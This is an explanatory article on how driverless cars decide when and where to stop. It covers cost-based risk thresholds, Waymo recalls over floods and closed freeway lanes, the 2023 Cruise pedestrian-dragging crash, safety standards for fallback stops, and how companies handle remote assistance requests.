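Eight of the nine flaws came from overly cautious settings or logic, and the other was probably a programming error. The eight are hard to fix because a buffer that causes needless stops may also prevent collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the car's speed. If, to use invented figures, a car needed 10 centimeters plus 3 centimeters for every mile an hour, it would need 85 centimeters on each side at 25 miles an hour but only 25 centimeters at 5 miles an hour. It could then slow down and drive between the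 boxes, as most people would.

The study tested open-source software that is now several years old, so it can't show how often commercial robotaxis made such mistakes. There is some evidence that they did. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking its road. The car's screen showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, but Waymo had published no explanation.

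Researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws in driving software. Some of the four open-source systems in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) would not pass a stationary car even when the next lane was clear. In *DynNPC* (2024), a car behind a slow vehicle hesitated between following it and changing lanes, and never overtook it. *STCLocker* (2025) looks for deadlocks in which several driverless cars wait for one another. Human drivers can settle who goes first at an intersection with a wave, but driverless cars need a rule, and the need will grow as fleets do.

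*SafePlanner* (2026) reports that one car didn't set off again after a stop sign because its route had changed at the wrong moment. Another stayed behind a stopped vehicle because its software lacked a necessary function. But in the same tests, a car also braked too little and hit the vehicle ahead. Making the whole planner bolder or more cautious would fix one kind of error and probably worsen the other.

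Repairs for specific situations are more promising. *FixDrive* (2025) automatically writes small changes to a car's driving strategy. With these changes, the Apollo driving software completed some simulated drives on which it had previously got stuck. The repaired software drove faster only when no vehicles or pedestrians were nearby.

### When the risk is worth taking

Stopping has a cost too. It delays the passengers and the traffic behind, and it may cause a rear-end collision. A planner should therefore drive on only if the expected harm from doing so is smaller than the cost of stopping:

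probability of harm × cost of the harm < cost of stopping

Dividing both sides by the cost of the harm gives a threshold:

drive on only if probability of harm < cost of stopping ÷ cost of the harm

Suppose a stop costs $100 in lost time, and driving on could cause a death, valued at $10 million. Both figures are invented, though US agencies value a death at roughly that amount when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The car should drive on only if the risk of causing a death is below 1 in 100,000. If the stopped car is blocking an ambulance and the stop costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000.

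The formula assumes that stopping removes the risk. If the stopped car might be hit from behind, the expected cost of that collision has to be added to the cost of stopping. The table gives a few more invented cases:

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Cost of the harm | Drive on only if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, possible person in the lane | $100 | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
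| The same, with an ambulance stuck behind | $10,000 | $10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fast road, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal rear-end collision if the car stops | $5,100 | $10 million | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Quiet street, an object that could at worst dent the bumper | $100 | $1,000 | 1 in 10 |

A fixed risk threshold is therefore too strict in some situations and too loose in others. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a car with an ambulance behind it will stay put even when the risk of moving is 1 in 10,000, avoiding an expected harm of $1,000 but causing a delay worth $10,000. If the threshold is raised to 1 in 1,000 to let the ambulance through, the car will also drive on along a quiet street when the risk is 1 in 2,000, accepting an expected harm of $5,000 to avoid a delay worth $100.

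The car also has options between stopping and driving on. Suppose there is a bundle in the lane and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is a person. Driving over it has an expected cost of $1,000, so stopping at a cost of $100 is better. Slowing down for a few seconds to get a closer look might cost only $1, and the car can carry on if the bundle turns out to be an empty sack.

It is very hard to know whether a risk is below 1 in 100,000, because an operator would need about 300,000 comparable decisions without harm to be 95 percent confident. Collecting that many may be feasible for passing a parked van, but an unfamiliar object has few comparable cases. The classifier's confidence score doesn't help much either, since it can be 99 percent even when the classifier has mislabeled a sofa as a vehicle.

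People also disagree about whose costs should count. An operator pays little when its car delays other drivers, but a fatal crash can bring lawsuits or close the business. Wan and colleagues consider that risk a reason for companies to make their planners as conservative as possible. If a stop cost the company $10 and a death cost it $100 million, its threshold would be 1 in 10 million, a hundred times stricter than the one for the quiet street. Fines for blocking traffic would bring the company's costs closer to the public's, but fines that were too high would encourage it to let its cars take risks.

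### Wrong predictions and half measures

Despite these incentives, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven on when they should have stopped. The most useful accounts are in the recall filings, although Waymo writes them itself.

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries.

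According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have incorrectly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Waymo doesn't say what the software predicted. A towed vehicle normally follows the tow truck, so the software may have expected the towed pickup to swing back into the turn lane and leave the way clear.

Waymo describes the pickup as persistently out of line with the tow truck, so a monitor that compared each prediction with what happened next should have had time to detect the error. The planner could then have slowed down and kept clear of the pickup's current position until the predictions matched its movement again.

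Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare", which may be true of the towing arrangement. But a rare object can stay on the road for a while, and every Waymo car that passes it runs much the same software, so a second car can hit it after the first, as happened here. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between December 20 and January 12, and filed the recall in February after several discussions with NHTSA.

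On April 20, in the incident behind the flood recall of 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". This happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, as Geo News reports in *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

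Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many hazards. If a person might step out from behind a van, a slower car can stop sooner and will do less damage if it hits them. Approaching floodwater slowly gives the car more time to turn back, but a car that continues into deep water can still float or lose its grip, even at low speed.

The recall covers only higher-speed roads, which suggests that the cars were better at stopping for floods on slower roads. The planner may have penalized stopping more heavily in fast traffic, where a rear-end collision is more dangerous. That would be reasonable for a puddle but wrong for a flood, and their surfaces can look alike.

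As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, without changing how the planner responds to water. The company applied these limits to all 3,791 affected systems on the day of the incident and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

### Closed freeway lanes

A closed lane is a different problem because the pavement may still be drivable. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and the company restricted freeway driving again.

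In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second would be a ranking error. For example, if the planner gives crossing a row of cones a penalty of 30 points and staying close to a merging truck a penalty of 50, it will cross the cones to avoid the truck, even though people may be working behind them.

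Cones along a freeway can stand 20 meters or more apart, which leaves room for a car about 5 meters long to pass between them. Human drivers see the whole row as a barrier, but a planner that treats each cone as a separate small obstacle will find a wide gap. A robotaxi may therefore drive through a long row of cones into a closed lane, even though a single cone on its hood can keep it from moving.

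In May, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée from San Mateo to San Francisco sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade recalled construction signs, lights and merging lanes, and thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighborhood.

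A car that is already inside a construction zone may block work vehicles if it stops and endanger workers if it drives on. Waymo's update therefore makes the cars slow down as soon as they detect that they *may* be in such a zone. This low threshold makes sense because slowing down does little harm. The update, which covered 3,871 vehicles, also improves recognition of construction zones and gives them a higher priority over other hazards. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) that the cars were returning to freeways in late July.

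Waymos entered closed freeway lanes again between October 1 and November 6, eight times in all, and three more did so on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo had tightened its operating limits on November 6 to prevent such entries, so the three on November 9 happened despite the new limits.

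The 11 entries came after at least 13 in April and May, so the June update didn't solve the problem, though it may have helped. Checking whether it did would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they passed in each period.

None of the 11 entries led to a collision or an injury, which is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if one in five such entries ended in a collision, there would be about a 9 percent chance of getting through 11 of them without one:

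0.8¹¹ ≈ 9%

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the testing and use of driverless cars, also objected to how a Waymo behaved during a *traffic break*. In this maneuver, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that workers can remove debris farther ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the Waymo tried to drive past the patrol car. According to Rivers, it briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

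A traffic break has no signs or cones, and much of the road ahead is empty. A planner that classifies the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle will tend to favor overtaking it. Hogan didn't know what a traffic break was when first encountering one, but slowed down because a police car was swerving across the road with its lights on. A general rule to stay behind a police car that is blocking the road would have been enough here, without knowledge of traffic breaks. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, but points out that people working ahead may believe the road is closed.

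On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The department's spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The DMV cited three such entries in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the traffic break, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the cars are still allowed on other streets and that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists.

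By November 17, Waymo had paused freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two days later it filed a recall for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on a permanent fix, so keeping the cars off freeways was the only remedy.

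By pausing freeway trips, Waymo is in effect admitting that it can't yet rely on the planner's judgment about closed lanes. Like a hard rule, the pause also prevents the many trips that would have gone well.

### An officer the car could no longer see

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over a collision on May 8, 2026. Police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when an officer signaled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection looked clear, the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

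The car had recognized the officer's signal. But according to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software did not fully retain the command while the officer was temporarily hidden, and the company identified no other collision with this cause. Waymo's cars had failed in a similar way at school buses, where some stopped and then set off while the red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

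Some production cars can keep a stop sign in memory until they have driven past it. An officer's command is harder to store because it has no fixed place or duration. It should last until the officer waves the car on, but the officer may instead walk away, hand over to a colleague or finish the job while a bus blocks the view. A car that never cleared the command would keep waiting, like the Apollo car that waited for parked bicycles. The car could keep the command while the officer is hidden, check again when the view clears, and contact a remote worker if nobody is there.

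The hidden vehicle was a separate problem, because the obstruction blocked part of the view and made the intersection look clear. A planner should not treat space it can't see as empty. But if it planned for a speeding car that might come out from behind every parked truck, the driverless car would stay stopped. Human drivers edge forward until they can see, which works well at an ordinary intersection but not when an officer has told them to stay where they are.

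Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Cars therefore drove without the update for at least four months after the collision.

The update is meant to help cars follow signals from police and other emergency personnel, but a car also has to work out who is entitled to give those signals. Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A uniform is some evidence of authority, but road workers and volunteers also direct traffic, and anyone can buy a reflective vest. Wrongly obeying a signal to stop usually just delays the car, while wrongly obeying a signal to go may send it into cross-traffic. A car can therefore stop for almost anyone, but it should have much better evidence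 of the person's authority before it runs a red light.

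## Choosing where and how to stop

A driverless car that decides not to drive on still has to choose where to stop and how hard to brake. Braking at once may cause the car behind to hit it, but continuing to the curb may hurt someone on the way.

### What the standards require

A fallback aims to bring the car to a stopped state called the minimal risk condition, which is less safe than its name suggests. J3016 sets no safety requirements and gives the condition's purpose as "to reduce the risk of a crash", so a car can meet the definition and still be stopped somewhere dangerous. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk doesn't have to be minimal by any objective measure.

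European Union rules define the maneuver as one that stops the vehicle "in a safe condition", which they equate with the minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues object that a car in that condition may still pose more risk than is acceptable. They also note that J3016 gives stopping in the lane as an example of *failure mitigation*, which it separates from reaching a minimal risk condition. By contrast, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard for these maneuvers, treats stopping in the lane as one of the regular ways to reach that condition. A second part of the standard, which ISO registered as a project in August 2024, is due to set detailed requirements for stopping on the shoulder.

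On June 24, 2026, the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026) and to monitor and report how the cars perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

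The UN texts use the term *mitigated* risk condition, which is more accurate. Two months before the vote, SAE, the engineering association that publishes J3016, pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that the draft would require manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach this condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a car that stopped across the exit of a fire station would count as having reached the condition successfully.

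The United States relies on manufacturers to voluntarily assess their own systems, as Kröger and Brettin (2026) explain in *Automated vehicles*. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

### Four ways to stop

A car in trouble can brake hard in its lane, slow down gently while following the lane, pull onto the shoulder, or carry on to the next exit. The table compares these options for a car traveling at 65 miles an hour on a freeway. It assumes hard braking at 8 meters per second squared, gentle braking at 2, five seconds to change lanes, and an exit one mile away that the car approaches at 45 miles an hour.

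| Option | Distance and time | What has to work | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | 53 m, 4 seconds | Brakes | A rear-end crash during the stop or afterwards |
| Stop gently in the lane | 210 m, 15 seconds | Brakes, steering, a view of the lane | A rear-end crash, mostly afterwards |
| Stop on the shoulder | 360 m, 20 seconds | The same, plus a view to the side and behind, and a free shoulder | Passing traffic, and rejoining it later |
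| Leave at the next exit | 1,600 m, 80 seconds | Nearly everything, at reduced speed | Little after arrival, but the fault may get worse on the way |

The later options leave the car in a better place, but they require more of its equipment to keep working for longer. A car can also start with one option and switch to another. The standard's table of contents lists a section on changing the type of maneuver (ISO, 2024).

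Cruise based how a car stopped on what it could still do. Cruise (2024), a filing with California regulators, lists five levels of malfunction. At the first level, a harmless fault, the car kept working until the end of its shift. At the second, a tolerable fault, it finished its trip and returned to the garage. At the third it pulled over. At the fourth it slowed gradually and avoided places such as intersections. At the fifth its main driving system had failed, and it stopped quickly in its lane. This order is sensible for equipment failures, but it doesn't help when a car with working equipment misinterprets its surroundings.

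How hard the car brakes matters most to the driver behind. An analysis in Cruise's filing cites research on how long people take to react. Most respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead, but they take about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Whether the car behind can stop in time depends on two distances:

room available = gap between the cars + robotaxi's braking distance

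room needed = speed × reaction time + braking distance of the car behind

Suppose that both cars are traveling at 30 miles an hour, 20 meters apart, and that the driver behind brakes at 6 meters per second squared:

| Robotaxi's braking | Its stopping distance | Driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds | Driver behind reacts in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (8 m/s²) | 11 m | Hits it at about 15 mph | Hits it at 30 mph, before braking |
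| Firm (4 m/s²) | 22 m | Stops in time | Hits it at about 19 mph |
| Gentle (2 m/s²) | 45 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Gentle braking prevents the crash in both cases, but it requires 45 meters of clear road ahead of the robotaxi. If a person is standing 20 meters away, the robotaxi has to brake harder, even though a vehicle behind may hit it. If it is stopping only because it has lost its data connection, it usually doesn't need to brake hard.

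In an earlier study, Brettin and colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and reaction times and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. They cite a British guideline, BSI Flex 1886, which likewise describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

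Such crashes also happen on real streets. Tandon and colleagues report that a speaker at the 2024 California hearing complained that driverless cars "stop suddenly" and cause accidents, but they give no count. Measuring the danger of fallback stops would require counting the crashes they cause separately from those caused by ordinary braking.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

After the crash in San Francisco, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise published both firms' reports with parts blacked out. Koopman recommends treating them as the most favorable account the company could give, but they still describe serious mistakes second by second.

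At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car without passengers was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street. A Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

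While the pedestrian was in its lane, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. But Koopman argues the car may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to take care around people in crosswalks, including by slowing down. The extra speed also left the car less time to react to anything unexpected.

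The Nissan hit the woman at 21.7 miles an hour without braking, and its driver later fled. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either would block the Cruise car's path, so it didn't treat the situation as dangerous.

The Nissan briefly carried her on its hood and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed about 6.5 meters in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking by then to avoid hitting her. It began to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

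Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that some drivers would have braked on seeing the Nissan strike her, almost three seconds before the second impact. Exponent agrees that some would have reacted, but doubts that they could have stopped in time.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second before driving on.

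The software detected the collision but got its location wrong. It located impacts by looking up where it had last tracked the object. The car's body blocked most of the lidars' view of the woman, leaving only one raised leg visible, bent toward the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it looked for a place to pull over. Pulling over may be reasonable when another car has scraped a door, because the damaged car can often still drive and would otherwise block the lane.

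The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, where this maneuver was supposed to end. But the map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find a better one. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite misjudging the collision.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. One of its wheels spun because her body resisted its movement. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. After 5.8 seconds, the software detected a mismatch in the wheels' rotation, treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

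Even this last stop took another three seconds, because the car responded to that level of malfunction by slowing gradually. Firm braking from 7.7 miles an hour or less would have taken less than one second. Slowing gradually protects the driver behind, but here the car needed to stop faster because a person was underneath it.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later interview, one of them saw a person "flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. How well they could see hardly mattered, because the car didn't wait for their answer.

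Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until a person has checked the scene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same point and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

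### What happened to Cruise

The next day, Cruise told regulators about the crash but did not mention the dragging. It relied on a 45-second video to show them the dragging, and in several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Reporters saw only a shorter video that left it out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise meant to deceive the regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but it did not interview the regulators.

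California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, also investigated the company, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman thinks Cruise had to halt its service mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, not because of the crash itself.

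The November recall addressed the pull-over. Cruise stated that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency also reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified and found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. It closed the investigation in January 2025.

### The case for and against stopping

The car in the Cruise crash should have stayed where it was, but in many of the cases that cities complain about, the car should have stopped somewhere else.

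Tandon and colleagues collected 11 incidents from news reports, court filings, public hearings and city documents, and labeled them by the part of the system that failed. Ten involve driverless cars and one a food delivery robot that blocked a fire truck. Most incidents have two labels, with five labeled as perception failures, six as planning failures and seven as control failures.

The study uses its labels rather loosely. Control normally means turning a chosen path into steering and braking, but the study applies the term to a car driving at night without headlights and to about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. The suggested remedy for the North Beach stops is to pull over before stopping, which mainly involves the planner. The study also describes the Cruise crash as a sudden stop that caused more harm, although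 Exponent's analysis shows that the car caused the additional harm by moving again.

Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Five of the 11 cases come from a single hearing. The news covers cars that block ambulances but not cars that stop harmlessly at the curb. The counts therefore can't show which failure is most common or how often fallbacks go wrong, but the cases show that a car can complete its fallback and still cause serious trouble.

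Engineers still have good reasons to prefer stopping. A moving car can run someone over and kill them within a second, and stopping removes that danger. Stopping also depends less on working equipment than any other response. A car that has lost its view of the road would have to rely on the failed equipment to find a better place to stop.

Cities and many researchers answer that this reasoning covers only the risk from the car's own movement. Other drivers have to swerve around a stopped car or wait behind it, as they did during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. A stopped car may also delay an ambulance, as one reportedly did after a mass shooting in Austin in 2026.

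Each side is right about a different situation. Stopping quickly is usually the best a car can do when it can no longer sense its surroundings or steer properly. But a car that works well and can't find a way forward can often still reach the curb or a side street, so halting in the lane is hard to defend.

After a collision, the car should stay still even if it seems able to drive. Koopman suspects that public anger over blocked streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily, though the reports don't confirm this. Complaints about blocked streets were reasonable, but a short wait for a remote worker would have delayed other drivers only briefly and could have prevented much greater harm.

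### How long the car should stay

A stop that is acceptable for one minute may not be acceptable for thirty. Suppose that a car is standing in a freeway lane that carries 20 vehicles a minute, and that 1 in 10,000 drivers fails to notice it in time:

chance of a crash within 1 minute: 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%

chance of a crash within 30 minutes: 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 6%

Whether it is safer for a car to stay where it is or creep to the shoulder depends partly on how long it will be stopped, but the car has to decide before it knows how long help will take. As an invented example, if creeping to the shoulder carried a 1 percent risk of a crash, moving would be safer only for stops longer than about five minutes.

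Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules cover in detail how to reach a minimal risk condition but contain very little on how to leave it. Under EU rules, the car may leave the condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The ISO standard always requires a person to be involved. German rules let a remote operator approve a maneuver that the car proposes, while Swiss rules require someone to come and drive the car if it can't leave by itself. None of these rules covers a car that has only partly failed, such as one that has lost its backup power supply but otherwise drives normally.

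The right response depends on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons, in three groups: failures and other disruptions during normal operation, reaching the limits of the operational design domain, and events the designers didn't consider. If a car stopped on the shoulder because of heavy rain, it can wait until the rain ends. Rejoining fast traffic may still be riskier than staying, even if the car works perfectly. If a failure stopped it in a lane, moving to the shoulder would usually help, but the car might swerve into the next lane or lose its remote connection halfway. Other drivers who are used to the stationary car may not expect it to move.

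The choice is less urgent on city streets, because traffic is slower and drivers are used to stopped vehicles. But the operator may still have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and making a move that is too risky.

Kröger and Brettin explored such choices by drawing decision trees for five of the reasons, in brainstorming sessions with up to eight people. In most of the cases they examined, the car reached its stopped state safely, but in some it would have kept driving under conditions it wasn't designed for. The trees help to find questions that a safety plan has to answer, but they contain no probabilities, so they can't show which option is safest. They also concern private cars. When a fleet has to stop, a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for ten.

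### Driving only where a stop is possible

A car could avoid these dilemmas by staying away from places where it can't stop acceptably. Kröger and Brettin propose adding this requirement to the operational design domain, so that a car would not enter such a road even if it could normally drive there.

Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to cars that people can drive from a distance. Suppose a robotaxi reaches a construction site it can't handle, and a remote driver steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, nobody is driving, and the car's own system may not be able to stop safely because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might brake as hard as it can, or hit a worker. Operators often try to prevent this by choosing routes with good network coverage, but they don't control the cell towers, so they can't guarantee a connection.

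The proposal therefore limits remote driving to places where the car can still perform a minimal risk maneuver by itself. The car would need a separate system that can do this even where the automated driving system can't drive a normal trip. The ISO standard, by contrast, makes the maneuver a function of the automated driving system. A separate system seems feasible, because stopping safely at a construction site is easier than driving through it. But it would still have to recognize workers and choose a clear path, because Brettin and colleagues consider braking blindly in a straight line an unsafe fallback.

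A strict version of the rule could be costly. Take a bridge that is 2 kilometers long and has no shoulder. At 45 miles an hour, a robotaxi crosses it in about 100 seconds. If a fault forces the car to stop immediately once in every 1,000 hours of driving, the chance that this happens on the bridge is:

100 seconds ÷ 3,600,000 seconds ≈ 1 in 36,000 per crossing

If driverless cars crossed the bridge 1,000 times a day, one would be stranded there about every five weeks. If avoiding the bridge added ten minutes to each trip, passengers would spend 6,000 extra hours traveling for each blocked lane prevented. That delay would not be justified if the bridge has light traffic and a tow truck nearby, but it might be if the bridge is the only route to a hospital.

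The operator could instead make the cars better able to keep driving for a minute or two after a fault, for example with backup steering and power. If cars could still reach the far end after nine out of ten faults, one would block the bridge about once a year.

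## Answering a car's request for remote help

A stopped robotaxi often needs only one piece of information to continue, such as whether a road is closed or whether a bus is picking up children. A worker in a distant office can usually supply it within seconds. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and the driverless truck company Aurora how they organize this work. All seven replied, but each left out some of what he had asked for. His office published the replies in one file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

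### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi is picking someone up at a busy hotel, and the staff have blocked part of the driveway with a luggage cart and a handwritten sign. According to Motional's letter, its car stops in this kind of scene and sends information about its surroundings and a proposed plan to a center in Las Vegas. A worker there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach a free outer lane. The software checks the surroundings again just before the car moves, and the car stays where it is if something is in the way.

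Motional's cars usually ask for help while they are standing still or moving very slowly. A Waymo may ask even when it could confidently drive on, because the company treats a second opinion as an extra safety measure. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a worker answers, for example because a truck blocking the lane has driven off. In a Tesla, passengers can also ask for help and talk to a worker through the car's audio system.

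Waymo sends each request to any available worker certified for that type of question. The workers don't watch particular cars, and they return to a shared pool as soon as they answer. Tesla's workers take requests from a queue and can't connect to a car whenever they like.

At Zoox, workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned next move. With video alone, a worker couldn't tell whether the car was about to go around an obstacle or wait behind it. Motional's workers see only the outside of the car. That protects the passengers' privacy, but a worker would not notice a passenger in trouble.

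The simplest request is a *confirmation check*, in which a worker confirms or corrects the car's interpretation of a scene before the car moves. Workers can also approve a plan, choose a lane or suggest a path around an obstacle. Tesla's workers can change the destination, lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, or move the car a short distance forward or backward. Some of Waymo's requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether the car is clean.

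The software then decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a worker suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room and followed the worker's next suggestion to merge. May Mobility's software can reject, change or delay a suggestion, and its system blocks expired commands, which is useful because advice can become wrong within seconds.

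If nobody answers, Aurora's trucks are supposed to perform a safe maneuver by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Motional also wrote that their cars can reach a safe state without a connection. Motional may send staff to the car if a worker can't solve the problem remotely. But none of the letters gives how long a car waits for an answer before it tries something else. A car that has stopped in a traffic lane to request help blocks the lane for as long as it waits.

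Zoox monitors how busy its workers are, and it can call in more of them or take cars out of service when there are too many requests. This works for a gradual increase, but not when many cars run into the same problem within minutes. That can happen in a power failure like the one in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos froze and blocked other cars, as Lung and Carlson (2026) recall in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

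After a collision, the remote worker's job changes to confirming that it happened. Waymo's letter states that the alert asking for confirmation should arrive in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". Taken literally, pulling over without confirmation conflicts with the main lesson of the Cruise crash, that a car should stay still until a person has checked the scene.

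In at least one case, a Waymo did wait. On January 23, 2026, it hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and walked to the curb. The car stopped in its lane, and a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. The report doesn't explain whether the software was waiting for the worker or stayed for another reason.

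### Network delay and response time

The time a car waits for an answer has several parts:

waiting time = delay to the worker + time until someone picks up + time to understand and answer + delay back to the car

Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. If a worker takes five seconds to pick up and answer a request, the car waits 5.3 seconds for an answer from a US center and 5.5 seconds for one from the Philippines. The worker's time makes up more than 90 percent of the wait in both cases.

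Markey had asked for the average and worst-case times until a person starts handling a request. The companies that gave figures mostly gave the network delay instead. Waymo wrote that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but an average can be low even when some waits are very long. If 999 requests take 5 seconds each and one takes 10 minutes, the average is still 5.6 seconds.

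The table combines the letters with figures that some companies later gave Markey's staff, which appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry:

| Company | Where the workers are | Network delay in one direction | Can a worker drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for emergencies |
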